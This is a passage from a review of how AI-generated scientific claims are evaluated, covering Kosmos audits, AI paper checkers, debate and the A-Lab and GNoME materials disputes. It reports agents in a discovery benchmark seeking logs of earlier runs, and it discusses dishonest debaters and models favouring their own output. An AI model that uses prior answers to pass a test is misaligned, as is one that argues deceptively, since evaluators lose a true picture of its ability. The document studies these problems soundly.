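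Experts often disagree. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, many of them on machine learning. When one set of reviewers preferred one paper to another, a separate set agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those reviewers were judging finished papers, which contain more evidence than proposals do.

People reading a proposal also tend to assume it will work. One reviewer thought an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that their success was hard to predict. After the experiments, reviewers looked at the measured results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned before.

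Some of the AI ideas' appeal also disappeared when researchers had to carry them out within a budget. Reviewers liked one AI idea because it included an evaluation by native speakers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then doubted that the improvement was real. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the study's findings.

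Expert ratings are most useful for what a reader can judge from the text: whether a claim is clear enough to test, whether it is plausible given what the field knows, and whether the proposed experiment is feasible. Si and colleagues had to end one project because the idea was too vague to carry out. Another participant found that a dataset named in an AI idea did not exist. A careful reader could easily have caught both problems in advance.

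A rating cannot establish that a plausible claim is true. Raters compare a proposal with what they already believe, so they may score a false hypothesis well because it fits accepted views, or a true one badly because it contradicts them. A laboratory can reasonably use ratings to remove unclear or unworkable proposals. If it also uses them to rank the rest, it should test some of the low-ranked ideas.

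### Accurate statements and wrong conclusions

A finished report gives reviewers more to check than a proposal does. Two evaluations of the AI agent Kosmos checked its reports in different ways. Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

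| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which combine data and literature into an interpretation, were the least accurate, though they are often what a reader most wants from a report. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The overall accuracy of 79.4% depends heavily on the mix of statement types, and a report with more interpretation would probably score lower.

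Mitchener and colleagues also asked seven academic groups how long they would have needed to obtain the findings of a full Kosmos run. The average answer was about six months, an estimate of effort that would be the same whether the findings were right or wrong.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested whole hypotheses instead of single statements. They had Kosmos analyse public datasets on how cells and tumours respond to radiation, then audited three of its hypotheses. For each, they built a null model by replacing the genes Kosmos named with thousands of random choices. If random genes did as well, the hypothesis had no special support from the data. One hypothesis concerned two genes, OGT and CDO1, which they tested separately.

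| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to such damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT activity predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 activity predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
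| Activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Ranked 61.3% of patient pairs correctly | 1.7% |

They judged the p53 hypothesis false, the CDO1 claim well supported and the 12-gene score uncertain. The score ranked patients better than most random sets of genes did, but for 37% of random sets, a higher score was associated with at least as large an increase in risk. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so a set of genes can predict relapse without revealing anything specific about the disease.

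The verdicts on p53 and CDO1 are both firmer than the evidence allows. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation at least as strong as the one for p53. Even a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance 8% of the time (2 orders in 24), so no result from four lines could have passed the usual 5% threshold. The audit shows that Kosmos had no good reason in the data to propose the link, but it does not rule the link out.

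Of 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out among thousands of genes in this dataset, a strong correlation in the same dataset is unsurprising. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data Kosmos had analysed and that an independent test would be better. A replication on new cell lines could show whether the correlation is real, and a laboratory experiment that altered CDO1 could show whether the gene affects the response.

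The two evaluations are consistent, because a report can be accurate in most of its statements and wrong in its main conclusion. Suppose 19 of a report's 20 statements correctly describe the dataset, earlier research and the results of calculations, but the last, its main conclusion, is false. The report is 95% accurate, but a laboratory that acted on it would be testing a false hypothesis.

A conclusion can also depend on several statements all being right. If there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, all five will be right only 33% of the time. A reviewer who checks a random sample of statements may not check the one that is wrong.

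An AI's conclusion may not follow even when every statement supporting it is correct. In a case described by Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled to about 22°C, a state that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found more of certain nucleotides, building blocks of RNA, and less of the materials that cells recycle into them. It also found that nucleotide levels were not strongly correlated with levels of the materials for making them from scratch, and concluded that the increase came from recycling. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data cannot rule out production from scratch.

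A statement can pass one kind of check and fail another. A scientist who repeated the analysis of the 12-gene score would find that it ranks 61.3% of patient pairs correctly and would mark that statement as supported. Only the comparison with random genes shows how many other gene sets do about as well. Reviewers should therefore identify the main conclusion, list the statements it depends on, and check those first. They should also ask what result chance would have produced.

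Nusrat and Nusrat warn that fluent writing makes these errors harder to notice, because an agent can make a weak correlation sound established by connecting it to well-known biology. They did not measure whether readers were misled, and their audit covers too few hypotheses to estimate how often Kosmos is right.

### Invented worlds with known rules

None of these raters or auditors could look up the right answer. Rowstron and Chadha (June 2026) avoided this problem in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing the laws to be discovered. In their stress test at the UK research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), an AI agent called Albert explored five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so remembering textbooks would not be enough.

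Albert could use three to six simulated instruments in each world. One part of the agent made initial observations, another proposed competing hypotheses and experiments, a third chose which to test, and a fourth ran the experiment. The cycle continued until Albert submitted a theory or reached 24 hours. Rowstron and Chadha tried several language models in the same system. AI graders then counted the correctly stated rules in each theory, and people checked many of the results.

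GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some rules in those three worlds that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, and stronger models have appeared since. The results show that an agent can infer unfamiliar rules by experiment, and that success in one field is a poor guide to success in another.

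In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to use them. Rowstron and Chadha do not call this cheating, since old results are useful evidence, but it meant those runs no longer tested whether the agents could make the discovery themselves. Rowstron and Chadha isolated later runs from one another. The same precaution applies when scientists evaluate an agent on a real problem that a colleague has already solved.

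A second task tested how agents handle noise. Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients for an alloy, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced its score. Readings were noisy, but the final score depended on the alloy's true quality, so an agent that chose a mixture because of one lucky reading would score lower than that reading suggested. Rowstron and Chadha ran each version of the system 50 times. Letting agents write their own code or keep notes on strategy did not reliably improve their scores. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

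The scores for the five worlds are higher than a working scientist could expect, because Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If an agent finds every rule in 30% of its runs, the best of three will be perfect about 66% of the time. Rowstron and Chadha could identify the best run because they knew the rules. A scientist with three conflicting theories from the same agent would still have to work out which was right.

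The scoring also ignored false claims. A theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scored the same as one with only the three correct rules. The test therefore measures how many of the true rules an agent finds, but not what share of its reported rules are true, which a reviewer needs to know before paying for an experiment. Rowstron and Chadha would like future versions to penalise false rules and to check whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

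## AI systems as checkers of scientific claims

Expert ratings are a weak guide to which AI proposals will work, and there are too few experts to check every report. One response is to have AI do the checking as well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, an AI reviewer that takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41 per paper. By contrast, one project needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026). An AI checker can also reread all the code and data, which few human reviewers have time to do. People don't have to trust the checker when it reports a flaw, because they can look at the equation it flagged and see whether it is wrong.

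### Why errors can be easier to find than results

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Refuting a claim can also be easy. A proof is valid only if every step is, so a counterexample to any step shows that the proof is invalid.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe a paper in an abstract branch of mathematics that contained a false claim. A language model that read the whole paper in a single pass accepted the claim. Their tool, PAT, divides a paper into parts, spends more computation on the difficult ones and then combines the reports. PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem, and a mathematician can verify the counterexample without trusting PAT.

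Checking a claim is not always easier than producing it. To confirm that a compound melts at 140°C, someone has to melt it, which repeats the original experiment. A checker also cannot see what a paper leaves out. The AI auditor in Luo and colleagues' study did little better than guessing until it had the execution records. Omissions matter in practice because AI-written papers often have serious defects. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) covers an assessment of 135 such papers, of which 114 (84%) had integrity problems.

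The larger the share of errors an AI checker catches, the more reassuring it is when the checker finds none in a paper. Suppose 30% of papers contain a serious error and a checker never raises a false alarm. If it catches 21% of the errors, a paper it passes still has a 25% chance of containing one. If it catches 90%, the chance falls to 4%.

### Finding errors in papers

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (its recall), and only 6.1% of its flags, about one in 16, matched a known error (its precision). Some of the other flags may have identified real errors that nobody had recorded, so Son and colleagues recommend that experts review the flags.

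Newer models do much better. Jayaram and colleagues tested on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. One pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%. These results are only loosely comparable with o3's 21.1%, because this test covered fewer kinds of error and graded answers more leniently. It also did not measure false alarms, since every paper was known to contain an error.

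Running a model many times is a poor substitute for PAT's division of labour. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs would leave a person with about 100 items to sort through. If the runs were independent, there would still be a 35% chance that all of them missed the critical error.

Authors have also tried an earlier version of PAT on their own papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% of 733 respondents said it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix, compared with 11.6% of 124 respondents at STOC, a theory conference. But only 64.8% of the ICML respondents and 55.8% of the STOC respondents thought its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Satisfied users may also have been more likely to reply.

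Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, so that they would know what reviewers should find. Some errors were subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term, and others were blatant, such as an abstract that contradicted the paper. The table shows how many of the astrophysics errors some of the 12 reviewers found.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
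|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 8.9% | 42.2% | 19.0% | 44.4% | 28.8% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

The choice of model made the biggest difference. Given the same one-sentence request, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of these errors and GPT-5.5 found 60.5%. Instructions also mattered. Claude Code could run code, but with the one-sentence request it only read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers but still never opened a cited paper. Skepthical did better on citations because its design forces it to open cited papers. That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, where the models' training already seemed to cover the literature.

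For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of flags on the original, unaltered papers were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A person who acted on them without checking would often change an equation that was right.

The highest recall so far comes from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on papers that evaluate public policies, using a fixed classification of errors. Recall was about 30% in early 2025 and about 83% in February 2026, and in July 2026 the model Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on papers with one known error each. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, as a careless AI-written paper may well do. The checkers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a person could skip. The test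 counts only errors in the classification, so it does not measure how well the checkers find other kinds.

### Rerunning published analyses

An AI checker with a paper's data and code can test the paper's claims as well as read them. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 conference papers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, organised the event with alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers.

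The title overstates the results. Agents fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, but that is an easy standard to meet because the average paper had 16 claims. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

A failed reproduction in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* event does not show that a paper is wrong. Some papers lacked the necessary materials, and some tests were smaller than the originals. Hugging Face offered early participants $20 of computing credit, which pays for little model training. Another AI system judged the results, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

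Economics journals have long required authors to publish their data and code, so a single study can check many articles. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations for 4,452 articles. It flagged discrepancies, meaning recalculated numbers that did not match the published ones, in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may or may not affect an article's conclusions.

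Their other result bears more directly on whether to believe the findings. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, enough to double it or reverse its sign. Such an estimate may be fragile even if it reproduces perfectly. Checking this on thousands of articles would have been impractical before agents.

Reproducing a paper's results is harder from raw data than from a finished dataset. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 human teams that tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the final dataset but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and chosen whom to exclude. An AI agent that starts from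 a finished dataset skips these steps, which account for most of the difficulty.

Replication differs from these checks because it requires new data. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) introduces ReplicatorBench, which tests whether agents can replicate studies in the social and behavioural sciences. An agent has to find the information it needs, preregister a plan, carry out the analysis and interpret the result. Some of the studies are known not to replicate, so an agent that confirms everything will score badly. The benchmark grades the agent's reasoning and whether it followed its plan, as well as its final answer.

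### Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion

The Kosmos reports showed that accurate statements can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Evidence that AI checkers work is scarcest for this kind of error. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and questions of interpretation from their test because such questions often have no agreed answer.

The limited evidence suggests that this skill improves more slowly than the others. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorted models' mistakes in data analysis by stage. Stronger models made fewer mistakes about the scope of a question and which variables to use, but they still made mistakes about how variables are related and what to conclude. POPPER's relevance checker had a similar weakness, passing more of the proposed tests than human researchers did.

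Models can check scientific papers well when the flaw is familiar. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several models a paper on recognising rescue gestures from drones, which reported near-perfect accuracy. Every model pointed out that the training and test data were not independent. The same people apparently appeared in both, so the system could have learned to recognise individuals rather than gestures. But this was only one paper with a well-known flaw, and a model that reports the same flaw in every paper would also have passed.

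### Shared blind spots

A second checker may catch errors that the first misses. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 30. If their failures are independent, both will miss about 9 errors (30% of 30). If they miss the same 30 errors, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Real checkers fall in between. For a correlation r between their failures, the share that both miss is

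0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 in the detections of pairs of reviewers. Correlations in that range would leave 13 to 20 errors in this example that neither checker finds. The best partner for a checker is therefore not always the one with the highest score. Skepthical was the best at finding errors in citations and Claude Code was the best at finding errors in numbers, and their detections were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04) on both types. Each added checker also produces its own false alarms.

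When two checkers share blind spots, comparing their findings can make the number of remaining errors look too small. The comparison borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals from one catch, then counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose there are 100 errors and each checker finds 70. If 49 of those are the same, the estimate is 70 × 70 ÷ 49, which gives the correct total of 100. If the checkers share blind spots and 60 are the same, the estimate is 70 × 70 ÷ 60, or about 82. The checkers have found 80 errors between them, so about two seem to remain when there are actually 20. Planting known errors avoids this problem, at least for the kinds of error that someone thinks to plant.

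A checker may also be biased towards work like its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more.

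A judge's preferences matter most when a system ranks hypotheses that it generated itself, because the same preferences shape both the proposals and the ranking. A model from another developer is a better judge, though it may have learned from many of the same texts. Asking the judge to identify a specific error also helps, because a person can confirm an error, unlike a preference.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's for 12 weeks. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them, so reviewers had more than opinion to rely on. Maier reports that the agents checked reliably when they ran the code. Two models with the same blind spot may both accept a wrong number in a paper, but if they rerun the calculation, both will get the right one.

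### What a proof checker settles

A computer can remove nearly all doubt about whether a mathematical proof is correct. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel accepts only valid steps, so it does not matter whether a person or an opaque AI system wrote the proof.

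Take Kepler's third law for a light planet on a circular orbit. Newton's law gives the Sun's pull as GMm/r², where G is a constant, M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. Staying on the circle requires a force of 4π²mr/T², where T is the length of the planet's year. Setting the two equal gives

T² = 4π²r³ / (GM)

The proof assistant Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from Newton's law of gravity, but only observation can show whether gravity weakens with the square of distance. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than the law predicts. The inverse-square premise is therefore only approximately true, even though the derivation is valid.

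The formal statement must also mean what its readers think it means. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because this simplifies proofs. Lean would therefore accept a proof that two bodies at zero distance exert no force on each other, even though the calculated force grows without limit as they approach each other. Someone who knows the physics has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

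Proof checking is still useful in experimental science, where much of an argument is mathematical. The proof assistant Lean could confirm, for example, that "lock before reveal" gives an unbiased estimate if the treatment was assigned at random, but not that the researchers had randomised it.

### Debate between models

Most scientific arguments are too informal to check in Lean. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way for people to judge claims beyond their expertise. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and take turns attacking each other's arguments, and a less expert judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would usually win.

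Early tests of debate used questions about a long story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge short passages, which a program confirmed were genuine. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, with people as debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

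Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill rather than information. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. An agent that has read 1,500 papers has information its judge lacks, so debate may work better for disputes about what the literature contains than for disputes about a difficult inference.

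Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were selected to be more persuasive. They were testing the objection that debate rewards persuasion, so a persuasive falsehood may beat an awkward truth. In their setting, the true answer was easier to defend because the judge could rely on the quotations.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit a long technical argument. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but any step they challenge is 99% likely to be sound, so the argument will probably look solid to the judge.

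Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other states how probable each part is, so it doesn't have to find the bad step. They prove that the honest side can win without far more computation than its opponent if the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. Whether scientific arguments meet that condition is an open question.

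Debate also cannot provide a missing measurement. In the case of the cooled mice, one debater could defend Kosmos's conclusion that the extra nucleotides came from recycling, and another could argue that the cells had made them from scratch, but argument alone would not settle the question. A good debate would quickly make this clear to the judge, and the next step would be to feed the mice a labelled ingredient and measure how much of it ends up in new nucleotides.

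## Materials cases: predicted crystals and the A-Lab dispute

A question that argument cannot settle needs a measurement, but a measurement can have several explanations. In 2023, the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists studied the same measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026, the developers gave up the claim that the compounds were new, but they stand by most of the identifications.

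### From a calculated energy to a powder

A crystal is a small block of atoms, called a unit cell, repeated in every direction. To predict a new crystal, researchers propose an arrangement of atoms and calculate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method. They then check whether the same atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other compounds.

Suppose X₂Y has an energy of −0.90 electronvolts (eV) per atom and XY₂ has −1.10, both relative to the pure elements. Together, one unit of each contains three atoms of X and three of Y, with an average energy of −1.00 eV per atom. A proposed compound XY with an energy of −1.03 is stable against decomposing into that mixture, because doing so would take energy. At −0.97, it could release energy by decomposing. The lowest energies at each composition, including those of mixtures, form a boundary called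 the convex hull. A compound on the hull has no lower-energy mixture to decompose into.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose 58 targets on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up half the product or less, another algorithm used the results to design a better recipe. Of the 355 recipes, 37% produced their target, and at least one recipe worked for 41 of the 58 targets (71%). Among these targets, calculated stability did not clearly predict which ones the lab could make.

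### Why one pattern can fit several structures

X-rays scatter off the layers of atoms in a crystal and reinforce one another at certain angles, producing peaks in a graph of intensity against angle. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A powder contains grains facing in every direction, so the graph loses information by compressing a three-dimensional structure into a single line. To identify a powder, software uses a method called Rietveld refinement, which starts from a proposed structure, calculates its pattern, and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

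Some structures are especially hard to tell apart by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 per atom while antimony has 51, so swapping the two hardly changes the pattern. A mixture of several known compounds can also look like one new compound.

The A-Lab dispute is mostly about disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms share the same set of positions at random. Crystallographers describe such a crystal by giving each position a fractional occupancy, such as half sodium and half potassium. Standard DFT calculations require a specific atom in every position, so they usually represent the crystal as ordered, with each element in its own positions. The ordered version is described by a different structure, and a database that lists only ordered crystals will treat it as a new compound.

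### The critique

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 compounds that the A-Lab team said it had made, including two that needed human help. The target made up more than half of the sample in 36 cases, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of those.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
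|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support an identification | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The third problem led Leeman and colleagues to estimate that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. Five of the 43 were close relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment, and the ancient Egyptians already used variants containing tin. Leeman and colleagues accepted that three compounds had probably formed as predicted, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

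MgTi₂NiO₆ shows how the disagreement arises. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions. Chemists already knew a compound with the same elements in the same proportions, usually written Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, in which magnesium and nickel share their positions at random. Separating the two metals lowers the crystal's symmetry because positions that were equivalent become distinct. The ordered model therefore has nine adjustable atomic coordinates, compared with five in the disordered model.

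The ordered model's extra coordinates do not explain anything that the simpler, disordered model leaves out. Ordering adds no new peaks to this compound's pattern and changes the heights of existing peaks only slightly. Leeman and colleagues got a satisfactory fit to the A-Lab's measurements with the known disordered compound and 2% nickel oxide. They argue that the A-Lab's data gave no reason to prefer the ordered compound, though they allow that very careful measurements of peak height might reveal it.

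Heat also favours disorder, which a DFT calculation at absolute zero does not account for. The arrangement with the lowest free energy is the stable one at a given temperature. At 1,000°C, mixing the magnesium and nickel at random lowers this crystal's free energy by about 0.015 eV per atom. To be stable in the furnace, the ordered arrangement would need an energy lower than the random one's by more than that amount.

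For some compounds the pattern does distinguish the two versions. Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ should have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's sample had none. The sample's unit cell measured 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) along each edge, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's 4.214 to nickel oxide's 4.172, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The product therefore had the intended composition, but it belonged to a series of magnesium-nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years.

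The critics conclude from such cases that before claiming a new material, researchers must show that it explains the data better than any known material that could plausibly be present, including unreacted ingredients and contaminants. For one target, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's model left several peaks unexplained, while a mixture of two ingredients and two known compounds accounted for all the obvious ones.

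The critics call this Occam's razor, and the rule relies on prior probability. Compounds known to form from these ingredients are more likely to be present than one nobody has seen. The explanation this favors does not always have fewer adjustable numbers, since a mixture of four compounds has many. The prior is reasonable in a field whose main database has around 200,000 entries, but a distinctive peak can still outweigh it.

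One weakness of the critique is that Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which reduced the quality of the data. They do not present their fits as definitive.

### What the correction settled

In their January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues conceded the point about novelty, writing that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science." The original paper described every target as new to the lab, meaning absent from the data that trained its recipe models. But it also said that, to the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no earlier synthesis reports, which is a claim that they were new to science. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it was in the training data and so was not new even by the narrower definition.

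That left 40 reported successes. The team reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 and classed the other four as inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. If the removed compound no longer counts as a target, the success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

Identification remains in dispute. The A-Lab team's best argument is that people have now repeated the machine's work and that referees reviewed their reanalysis. The team can also point out that it tested whether a machine could plan and carry out unfamiliar syntheses, which does not depend on whether anyone else had made the compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, a project leader, made a similar argument in December 2023, replying that a human could certainly refine the samples better but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve (Chemistry World, 2024).

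The critics' best argument is that better fitting cannot add information that the measurement lacks. If the ordered and disordered versions of MgTi₂NiO₆ have almost the same diffraction pattern, manual fitting provides no more evidence for the ordered version than automated fitting did. On this view, X-ray diffraction alone is inconclusive for many more than four compounds.

The two counts may differ partly because the two sides define success differently. Mg₃NiO₄ counts as a success if the goal was to make that composition in that general type of structure, but not if the goal was the predicted arrangement of atoms. The original team sometimes used the looser standard openly, switching to a disordered model when it suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit. But the stability calculation that selected the target was for the ordered crystal, so making the disordered one does not confirm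 the prediction. New measurements on the samples would help resolve the dispute more than refitting the existing data.

### GNoME: real, new or trivial?

Disorder raises the same doubts about the roughly 380,000 crystals that Google DeepMind's GNoME rated stable. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them. According to Leeman and colleagues, GNoME's developers explained that its training data came from a 2021 copy of the main database of known inorganic crystals. They therefore count a predicted compound as a success if chemists reported it after that copy was made.

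That is a fair test on held-out data, and the critics agree that it counts in GNoME's favour. But it includes only successes, because chemists seldom publish failed attempts to make a crystal. We therefore cannot tell from the 736 successes what share of the listed crystals is real.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. In many of the predicted crystals, nearly identical metals occupy separate positions. One separates terbium from samarium, although their ions would almost certainly mix because they have the same charge and almost the same size. Nearly 11% of the stable entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, plutonium or technetium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so a new actinium compound is unlikely to be useful.

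Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten stable entries at random and matched every one to a known structure, usually one with higher symmetry. If 30% of the list had no such match, a random sample of ten would all have matches only about 3% of the time. An entry with a match can still have value, because they count a new composition within a known structure type as a new compound. They were impressed that GNoME had found such a compound in a complicated family of alloys. They object to compositions that are trivial variations on known ones, and to atomic ordering that is unlikely to exist in a real material.

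Their most useful check for a list this long compares its mix of symmetry types with that of known crystals, which requires no chemistry on individual entries. The two most common symmetry types among known inorganic crystals account for about 16% of them, but for only about 2% of GNoME's stable list. The four most common types on GNoME's list make up about a third of it and all lack a centre of symmetry, and such types are rare among known crystals. This kind of comparison can show that a list has a systematic problem before anyone pays for a synthesis, though it cannot identify the bad entries.

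A separate complaint is that the list contains duplicates. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 article in the chemistry magazine C&EN, covered work by the mathematician Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool. They found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME, along with 43 triplets and one quadruplet, for a total of 1,313 redundant entries, or about 0.3% of the stable list. Near-duplicates are a larger problem, as more than 10% of the stable crystals may be close copies of existing ones with an atom or two replaced. Critics have called for the GNoME paper's retraction.

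Duplicates are hard to spot because researchers can describe the same crystal with many different unit cells. *Data Science exposed thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (2026), a July talk, adds that almost any small disturbance of the atoms can change the unit cell abruptly. Kurlin's group instead compares crystals by geometric measures that do not depend on the choice of cell.

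The C&EN article also criticised databases of measured crystals. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, who curate one of them, replied in *Duplicate dilemma*. They point to the compound ROY, which has more than 90 entries in their database from separate structure determinations. Repeated measurements are useful evidence, so a database of experiments has good reason to keep them. This defence does not apply to GNoME, because a duplicate there is the same prediction counted twice.

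### MatterGen's test compound

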